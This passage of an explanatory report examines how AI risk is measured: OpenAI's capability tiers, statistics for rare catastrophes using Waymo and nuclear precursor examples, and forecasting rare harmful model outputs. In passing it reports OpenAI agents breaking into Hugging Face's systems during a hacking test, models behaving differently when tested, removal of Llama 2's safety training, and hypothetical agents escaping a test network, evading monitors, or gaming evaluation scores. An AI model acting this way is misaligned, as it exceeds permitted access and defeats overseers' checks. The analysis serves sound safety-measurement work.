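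The pause also had a second cause. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its models. So we can't tell from the length of the pause how much extra time the Critical tier alone would have required.

Before August, OpenAI had also strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch since February. Without that work, 27 days between the first warning and the release would have been very little time. But the company had expected in April 2025 to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and in August 2026 it was still promising a revision. When it rated another model Critical in October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) cited the April 2025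 version.

### Should evidence from use change a model's tier?

Tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, and its users may be the first to notice. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on those capabilities because people keep finding better ways to use models, such as software that lets a model work through a long task in stages. The effect of evidence from use should depend on what it reveals.

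| Evidence after release | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| A user gets the model to do something above the threshold that it had failed to do in tests | Move the model to the higher tier |
| People repeatedly get round a safeguard | Keep the tier, but strengthen the safeguard or restrict access |
| Few or no reported incidents | Keep the tier |
| New tests show that the original score was too high | Consider a lower tier |

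One well-documented case is enough to prove that a model has an ability, so a model can move up a tier quickly. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence for moving it down. The safeguards may be working, in which case removing them would bring the danger back, or harm may have occurred without anyone noticing.

No developer's framework considered here sets out such a rule in full, though OpenAI's documents contain parts of it. Its Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers retrain it, makes the old one out of date. OpenAI also reviews its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The Frontier Governance Framework lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among its sources for assessing risk. But neither framework specifies how many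 incidents, or what kind, would move a model to another tier.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how safeguards can change while the tier stays the same. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High. Sol kept that rating after the break-in, but OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring for all training and testing that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company was judging, at each stage of a model's life, whether the combined protections were sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The same model can therefore need different safeguards in a sealed training environment than on a customer's computer.

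Toh and Jain propose a more explicit rule, in which a model's incident history affects how freely people can use it within its tier. A model whose safeguards users can remove, or whose developer hasn't yet shown that it is safe, either gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until better evidence arrives. The rule gives developers a reason to collect evidence from use. It could also discourage them from reporting incidents, since they would lose customers over a bad record, so a regulator would need its own way to find out about incidents.

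Observing ordinary use can also correct for models that behave differently when they notice a test. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report from December 2026, describes OpenAI's plan to combine this observation with fixed tests and with AI agents that search for weaknesses. Fixed tests allow comparisons between generations of models but cover only known problems. The agents can find new problems but don't measure how often they occur in practice.

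### What capability tiers leave out

The main argument for basing tiers on capability is that it lets people act before anyone is hurt. OpenAI notes in its framework that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. If a model could help an expert create a new pathogen, waiting for an incident could lead to millions of deaths. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or irreversible and tools available in 2021 could not have caused it in the same way.

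The best approach may depend on the type of harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustments where harm builds up slowly, and a fast response where harm is frequent and spreads quickly. On this view, a developer needs a capability tier for pathogens but not for every kind of scam.

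Toh and Jain mainly criticize capability thresholds for specifying what a developer should do but not who should have the model. This gap matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't block users or repair weak safeguards once people have downloaded a copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Tests of the original model would then be weak evidence about the altered copies.

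One proposal would sort models into risk tiers by capability, autonomy, area of use, and a combination of purpose and safety record. A model's tier is the highest it reaches on any of these scales. A program for teaching chemistry would normally be in the lowest tier and open to anyone. If it could also run for days and order materials without asking, its autonomy would push it towards the top tier, where only approved organisations have access. Independent bodies, not developers, would assign the tiers. The scales would need precise cut-offs before two assessors could be expected to agree.

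The criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's framework, because rating a model's capability is only the first step. The company then has to report how someone could cause severe harm with that particular release, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. Safeguards can include restricted access. For example, a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, while other users got a version that refused more requests.

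A model's tier is still a poor guide to how much people use it. GPT-6.1 Terra has the same Critical rating as Astra, at one-tenth of the price per token. OpenAI made Terra available to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and suggested using it for bulk work such as reading invoices. Terra kept the protections OpenAI had built for Astra. But if the lower price led people to run ten times as many tasks, and the chance of a harmful action per task stayed the same, the expected number of harmful actions would rise tenfold with no change in tier.

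Critics also disagree about whether the thresholds are in the right place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It warns that AI could make human hackers much more effective well before it automates their work. OpenAI reported reaching Critical less than 17 months after publishing the definition, so that threshold was less remote than it looked. The concern about the stage before automation still stands, because a model could help a thousand mediocre hackers work like experts without carrying out an attack alone.

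The same commentary argues that misuse of hosted models is fairly manageable, because people will probably notice small cases before large ones happen, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable when applied to fraud or ordinary hacking, where attackers usually try a method many times. It is weaker for an attack that succeeds the first time, and withdrawing the model doesn't help if someone has stolen its weights.

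Outsiders often can't tell what a tier commits a company to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

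Stelling and colleagues want each capability threshold to have a matching threshold for safeguards. For example, a developer might commit in advance to pause development or release if a model can complete a given type of attack and its safeguards don't stop a stated share of misuse attempts. Someone outside the company could then check both the capability and the safeguards. The low scores call for some caution, because the researchers judged written commitments rather than company practice, and one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write the standard they used. But the lack of measurable limits is visible in OpenAI's own framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk and lets the company decide what is sufficient.

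OpenAI may relax its safeguards for a model without changing the model's tier if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

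### Can one score combine capability and safeguards?

Concordia AI's monitoring platform combines models' capability and safety results into a risk index. This addresses part of the criticism, since a capable model with good safeguards can score better than an equally capable one without them. The index also makes risk easy to plot over time, but very different models can get the same score.

A simple version of the index could multiply the capability score by the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. A model with a capability score of 80 that refuses 90% of harmful requests would have an index of 8, as would a model with a capability score of 20 that refuses 60%. If someone found a way around all the refusals, the first model's index would rise to 80 and the second's to 20. Open-weight models are normally in this situation, because users can remove the safety training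 themselves.

OpenAI's figures show how much an index can depend on such details. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so 8.5% got through with Astra and 41% with Sol. OpenAI had placed Astra in a higher tier than Sol, but the simple index would count Astra as riskier only if its capability score were more than 4.8 times Sol's.

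Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, ten attempts would yield at least one answer from Sol 99% of the time and from Astra 59% of the time. Astra's advantage would shrink from a factor of 4.8 to about 1.7. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may ban a persistent user before the tenth. Neither factor is therefore right for every attacker, but an index would have to use one of them.

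Averages cause a similar problem when an index covers several kinds of danger. A model that scored 90 for biological weapons and 10 for each of four other risks would average 26, well below a model that scored 40 on everything. Toh and Jain avoid this by taking the highest tier on any scale, and OpenAI does so by rating each ability separately. Shanghai AI Lab also examined seven types of risk separately and assigned a zone to each except collusion between agents. It found that safety scores for hacking, manipulation and collusion were gradually falling among newer models. A single total could have hidden this decline if the models had improved in other areas.

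## Why do trends say little about rare catastrophes?

Developers sort models by capability partly because the harms they worry about most may never have happened. A low or falling number of incidents can be a badly misleading guide to the chance of a rare catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an event that kills thousands of people or causes damage of around $100 billion or more.

Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for unlikely but very severe risks, and that there are no relevant data for loss of control. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

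### How much does silence prove?

Suppose a system has completed n tasks without a catastrophe, and each task independently has the same probability p of causing one. The chance of getting through all n tasks safely is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

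n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n, which is known as the **rule of three**. If the probability were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. The true probability may be far below the bound, or even zero, but we can't tell that from the record.

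The rule helps interpret statements like OpenAI's that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model. After 500 sessions, that record would be compatible with a rate as high as one serious case per 167 sessions, while after 500,000 the upper bound would be about one per 167,000.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

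The same formula gives much smaller distances for more common outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take longer, since a car with half the death rate needs twice as many miles to produce 96 deaths.

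Ten years later, Waymo had nearly reached the smaller figure. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But those miles weren't free of deaths. *Data*, a news article about the company's record in Phoenix, mentions one death in federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

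The human death rate includes deaths no matter who was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one, even though the Waymo may not have been to blame. If it was the only death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none in 271 million miles about 21% of the time. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French news report from September 2026, notes that Waymo had still not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

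*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and companies in the car industry for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with the exact formula above. It matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because the normal distribution works well with 96 deaths.

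The record of AI catastrophes covers only a few years, in which none occurred. If catastrophes come once a century on average, each year has about a 1% chance of one, and the chance of five quiet years is 0.99^5, or 0.95. If they come twice a century, that chance is 0.98^5, or 0.90. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after five quiet years, give the lower one a 51% probability. It would take about 295 quiet years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

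The rule of three relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for only five trials, but the exact formula still works. Under that formula, five years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above 45%, at 95% confidence.

The bound looks more impressive when we count conversations instead of years, but it is no more useful. If people have held 10 billion conversations with no catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 per 10 billion. But if they hold another 10 billion next year, that bound still allows three catastrophes that year.

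An estimate based on a short record therefore depends mostly on what else is known. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's approach. Nobody builds a self-driving car without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. An 18th-century formula by Pierre-Simon Laplace uses no such prior knowledge and starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After five years without a catastrophe, it puts the chance of one in the sixth year at one in seven, a figure that comes mostly from the starting assumption.

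### Frequent small harms hide rare large ones

The number of incidents can fall while the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents a year, costing $10,000 each, and there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an event costing $100 billion. Now suppose better safeguards halve the number of ordinary incidents, while a more capable model doubles the chance of the large event.

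| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents per year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Loss from ordinary incidents | $10 million | $5 million |
| Yearly chance of a $100 billion event | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss from that event | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total expected loss | $110 million | $205 million |

Incidents fell by half, but the expected loss rose by 86%. A database of incidents would almost certainly show only the improvement. Even if the large event happened, the incident count would only rise from 500 to 501. Adding up the recorded losses wouldn't help either, because in 99.8% of years the large event doesn't happen and the total falls from $10 million to $5 million.

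A longer record doesn't help much either. If the later conditions lasted for ten years, there would be a 98% chance of no large event, and the average recorded loss would then be $5 million a year, about one fortieth of the true expected loss. In nearly all the remaining cases there would be one large event, and the average would be around $10 billion a year, almost 50 times too high. The average would be right over many thousands of years.

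Real losses come in many sizes. A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if rare, very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since one billionaire in a group of 1,000 people may own more than the other 999 together. Adding one more person to the group would hardly change its average height, because human height isn't heavy-tailed.

A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution:

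chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. Suppose that m is $10,000 and α is 1.1. Losses above $10 million then make up only about 1 in 2,000 incidents, yet they account for half of the expected loss. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the average loss in such a record, even if calculated correctly, would miss half the expected loss. If α were 3, losses above $10 million would account for only a millionth of the expected loss.

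These values of α are invented. To estimate the real value for AI, researchers would need records of large losses, which are missing. They could fit a curve to the small losses and extend it, but this assumes that the same process produces small and large losses, which is probably untrue of a $14,000 cryptocurrency scam and an engineered pandemic.

### When the process changes

If rarity were the only problem, more data would eventually solve it. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so measuring a death rate to within 5% instead of 20% takes 16 times as many deaths. Collecting that much data is slow, but it works as long as the process that produces the events stays the same.

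Past incidents are a reliable guide to future rates only while conditions stay similar, and with AI they rarely do. Within a year, OpenClaw gave people a new way to run agents, the hacking risk rating of OpenAI's models rose from High to Critical, and GPT-6.1 Terra made a Critical-rated model much cheaper to use. A new model, tool or access rule can make a rate estimated from earlier data out of date, and collecting more of the old data won't fix that.

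Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in 100 million tasks, or 1 per million. A new tool then raises the true rate to 5 per million, and agents cause another 50 incidents in the next 10 million tasks.

| Data used | Incidents | Tasks | Estimated incidents per million tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 100 million | 1.0 | ± 20% |
| Everything | 150 | 110 million | 1.4 | ± 16% |
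| Since the tool | 50 | 10 million | 5.0 | ± 28% |

The estimate from all the data has the narrowest margin of error, but it is too low by a factor of 3.7. Adding more tasks from before the change would make the estimate look more precise while moving it closer to the old rate. The margin measures only random variation, so it doesn't reflect the change in the rate.

With 50 new incidents, an analyst can see a break in the trend and start a new series. A change in the risk of catastrophe is much harder to see, because the series is all zeros before the change and very probably all zeros after it. Starting a new series would also leave the analyst with almost no data. This is one reason developers estimate lead time from capability tests instead of waiting for a trend in severe incidents.

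The same difficulty affects Waymo's 271 million miles. According to Clubic, the cars drove 50 million of those miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If a software release in late March had changed how the cars respond in emergencies, only those 50 million miles would test the new behaviour directly. Even if no one had died in them, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

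Waymo accepts part of this point. It calls its crash figures retrospective and relies instead on a "safety case" to establish whether a release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The crash figures also come from a limited range of conditions. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow.

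Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be too strict. Evidence about a car's brakes, for example, should still count after a patch that corrects its map. But someone has to judge which evidence still applies, because the statistics can't settle that. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends calculations that assume nothing changes because they show the most a record could prove. If a record is too short to support a claim even under that assumption, it can't support the claim under real conditions.

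### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Some philosophers argue that a record without an extinction gives no information about the risk of extinction. Suppose that on each of 1,000 inhabited planets, AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After a century, about 366 planets would still have inhabitants. If the chance were 2%, about 133 would. In both cases, every surviving historian would find a past without an extinction, so on this view the record can't help them tell whether the risk was high or low.

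This is an **observation selection effect**, in which the way observers come to exist, or to have data, limits what they can observe. A more familiar example is an investor who judges a strategy only by the funds still in business. The strategy looks safer than it was because the failed funds are missing from the sample.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. A person has a 36.6% chance of being alive after a century if the yearly risk is 1%, but only 13.3% if it is 2%, so survival favors the lower risk by a factor of about 2.8. Critics often use the example of a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have lived to observe anything else, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Critics also reject the comparison with failed funds, because the investor has a biased sample of many funds, whereas humanity has one history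 and isn't choosing it from a collection.

The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted. The argument for taking it for granted is most plausible for dangers that preceded humanity, such as asteroid impacts that could have prevented humans from evolving. It is weaker for AI, because most people alive today were alive before modern AI systems existed and could have wondered then whether they would survive them, much as the prisoner could before the shots.

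The dispute also matters little when the record is short. If survival counts as evidence, five years without a catastrophe favour a yearly risk of 1% over one of 2% by a factor of 1.05, and if it doesn't, the factor is 1. The two views would give very different factors over several centuries, but no record of AI is that long.

Most catastrophes would leave plenty of witnesses. An attack that killed a million people would quickly appear in incident databases. Selection bias is a more practical concern when an event destroys the evidence of itself, as when a model evades human control without its monitors noticing. The most serious cases would then almost never be reported, and investigators would find a clean log whether the model had behaved well or escaped their notice.

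### Where trends do help

The best argument for using trends is that rare and common harms often have the same causes. The chance of a catastrophe can be written as a product:

catastrophes per exposure = incidents per exposure × share of incidents that become catastrophic

Trends measure the incident rate. If the share of incidents that escalate to catastrophe stays about the same, halving the incident rate also halves the risk of catastrophe. In the invented loss figures above, the expected number of catastrophes rose from 1 to 4 per million ordinary incidents, so the risk of catastrophe rose even though incidents fell.

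In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on the same engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) applied this reasoning to RAND's figures. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from being fatal when a computer is driving. From RAND's graph, he estimated that a million miles would be enough to show that the cars crashed no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

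Waymo's results allow a partial check. The company publishes percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided, from which one can work out the totals.

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Serious share | 5.7% | 1.6% |

Injury crashes fell by 82% and serious ones by 95%, so the more common outcome moved in the same direction as the rarer one and, if anything, understated the improvement. Three serious crashes are too few to measure precisely what share of injury crashes are serious. But even if the long-run average for that distance were nearly nine serious crashes, the top of the 95% range, the share would be about 4.8%, still below the share for human drivers.

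A separate study by the IIHS, the insurance industry's research institute, found a similar reduction over 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. According to Clubic, the study found that injury crashes were 81% below the human rate and all crashes were 68% below it. In Austin, however, the robotaxis crashed at a rate 4% above that of human drivers, so the cars can do worse in one place even when the overall figure is good.

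The total number of injury crashes can also hide differences between kinds of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. If rear-end collisions are less likely to kill than other crashes, the total will be a poor guide to deaths unless analysts separate the types.

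Even this unusually good record gives almost no information about a cyberattack that took over the whole fleet. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible source of new and serious crashes. Waymo operates more than 4,000 robotaxis, and an attacker who controlled them all could cause thousands of crashes at once. Ordinary driving doesn't test the defences against such an attack, however many miles the cars cover. The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, but a single flaw in shared software could affect every car on the same day.

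Trends in a common harm are a useful guide to a rare harm when both begin in the same way, the same safeguards act on both, and the chance of the common harm escalating into the rare one is reasonably stable. An analyst should be able to describe the steps from the minor harm to the catastrophe before relying on the trend.

| Common harm | Rare harm | Do they share causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes with injuries | Robotaxi crashes with deaths | Largely |
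| Robotaxi crashes with injuries | A cyberattack on the whole fleet | Hardly |
| Small frauds with cloned voices | A very large fraud with a cloned voice | Partly, though large payments usually face more checks |
| Careless medical advice from a chatbot | A chatbot helping an expert make a new pathogen | Hardly |
| An agent deleting files by mistake | An agent deliberately escaping control | Perhaps not, and the risks may move in opposite directions |

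The last case is especially misleading. Researchers at the Loss of Control Observatory thought that agents' limited ability might explain most of the severe losses in their collection. More capable agents should make fewer such mistakes, so incidents could fall, but those agents could also be better at evading control if they ever tried to. Someone who tracked only the number of deleted folders would conclude that agents were becoming safer in general.

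It is often easier to judge whether an incident could have escalated by examining its details than by looking at the trend. Near misses and forecasts of rare model behaviour can provide some of the evidence for that judgement.

Trends can also refute exaggerated claims of danger. By the rule of three, a period without a catastrophe is strong evidence against any theory that predicted three or more in that period. Suppose one forecaster predicted one catastrophe in the first year and a doubling every year after that, for a total of 31 in five years. Another forecaster gave a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in the first year and also expected it to double every year. The second forecaster's expected total over five years is only 0.031, which leaves a 97% chance of no catastrophe. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore refute only the first forecast, even though both predicted the same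 growth rate.

For common harms, we can use the data to test a claim about growth directly. The Observatory's count for July 2026 was about a sixth of what its earlier growth rate implied. That is good evidence that growth did not continue at the earlier pace, even though the true rate per task remains uncertain. It is much weaker evidence about whether one of those agents could cause a catastrophe.

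## What can near misses and other early signs add?

Serious damage to a reactor core is too rare for its trend to be very informative, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies **precursors**, which are observable events on the path to a more serious accident. Many near misses are precursors, and so are incidents that could easily have become much worse. AI developers can analyse their own close calls in the same way. They can also test how near a model comes to a failure it hasn't yet produced.

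### How the nuclear programme works

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff read inspection reports and the event reports that plant operators file, and look for events that would have led to severe core damage if other things had failed too.

NRC analysts then match the observed failures to a risk model of the plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that end in core damage. They take these failures as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The agency once aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year.

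Staff screen out most reports before this stage, for example when a component failed but all its backups were intact. Operators submitted 165 reports for 2024, of which staff screened out 141 and analysed 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme mainly aims to measure the combined risk from all plants over a given period. If a year produced 20 precursors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, adding the chances would give 0.002 expected accidents a year, or one every 500 years. Analysts can therefore estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened, though the estimate is only as accurate as the risk models used.

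### Three safeguards and a shared cause

Suppose an AI agent gets out of the closed network where its developer is testing it. Three safeguards remain: a program that monitors the agent's actions, an engineer who reviews them, and an alarm that cuts the connection. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose all three rely on the same activity log, which is down 1% of the time. When it is down, none of them works. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so it must fail about 9.1% of the time when the log is working. The chance that all three fail is then:

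0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

| | Independent safeguards | Safeguards that share a log |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one safeguard fails | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all three fail | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| Chance that all fail after adding a similar fourth | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The shared log makes a complete failure almost 11 times as likely, yet each safeguard's own record looks the same as before. Adding a fourth safeguard that reads the same log hardly helps. Giving one of the safeguards its own data source would help more.

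Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of experience with pumps and valves. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. By the rule of three, a monitor that has worked in all 30 real tests could still fail 10% of the time, and showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 would take about 3,000 real tests without a failure. Some researchers now break possible AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps and estimate the probability of each, but modelling how the steps depend on one another remains an open problem.

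Even a rough analysis is useful for finding shared causes. An engineer doesn't need exact probabilities to notice that three safeguards would fail together.

### Why a fixed ratio doesn't work

A much simpler method would be to count minor accidents and estimate the number of major ones from a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 caused no injury, 29 caused minor injuries and one caused a major injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

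Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived, as Manuele noted in *Heinrich Revisited* (2002). The more basic objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. A chemical plant that gives its workers better gloves may halve the number of cut fingers without changing the chance of an explosion.

The ratio can vary widely even within one activity. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while its robotaxis had 61.

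Precursor analysis avoids this problem by giving minor events different weights. An agent misreading a date adds almost nothing to the estimated risk of a catastrophe, while an agent leaving its test network may add a lot.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

A developer can also look for early signs before anything goes wrong. Jones and colleagues used the fact that a model which refuses a dangerous request nearly always has some small chance of answering it. Their method measures that chance for many requests and uses the highest values to predict what will happen in a much larger number:

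1. The researchers took between 100 and 1,000 queries of the kind they wanted to forecast, such as attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each query, they measured the probability p of a harmful answer. They mostly calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to each piece of a chosen harmful text, which works even when p is far too small to find by sampling.
3. They converted each p into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises as a harmful answer becomes more likely.
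4. They plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, then fitted a straight line and extended it to rarer queries.

The line has the form:

log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

Roughly 1/n of all queries score higher than the riskiest query in a sample of n, so the predicted score of that riskiest query is −(log n + b)/a. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and the researchers had reasons to expect the one that gives a straight line.

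An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. The developer measures the values in the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². If the developer sent the model 1,000 queries and read one answer to each, it would almost certainly see nothing harmful. The forecast would still show that someone among a million users could easily find a query that gets a harmful answer.

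Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts for the riskiest query on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large.

The method also worked in a smaller test that was closer to real use, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

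These results depend on two assumptions: that the tail continues along the same line, and that the test queries resemble those that users will send. Attackers who adapt to the model break the second assumption. Even the longest forecasts, which predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer, covered at most 500,000 queries, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. A popular service handles billions of queries.

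Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method during deployment. A developer could track the highest probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the model could run at low risk. This would give the developer some warning before a failure occurs.

### Do the forecasts hold up?

The hardest published test so far used real prompts from chatbot users, labelled as toxic in a dataset. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

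A small test may miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 250 prompts has only a 22% chance of including at least one, while a million prompts from users will include about 1,000. If the test includes none, a line fitted to the test results describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully won't reveal the dangerous ones.

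Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that the line fitted to a small test also predicts the worst results in a larger set. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial ones. They also warn that a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing a secret after the part of its reply that is scored.

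The original method was also weak because it used specific harmful phrases as stand-ins for harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated how often a model gives any answer that a judging program considers harmful. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then gave less weight to answers the normal model was less likely to produce. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the normal model repeatedly.

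Their results also show that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast based on one version of a request may not apply to another.

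Developers can also estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, much as a precursor analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, then 1 in 1,000 prompts passes the third level. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 queries. But they generated the prompts artificially, and caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

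Any such estimate can mislead if the sample is small. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared how heavy-tailed a model's toxicity scores were with and without a disturbance to its inputs. The difference looked large with 2,000 prompts, and the fit passed a standard check, but the difference shrank by a factor of 30 with 30,000 prompts.

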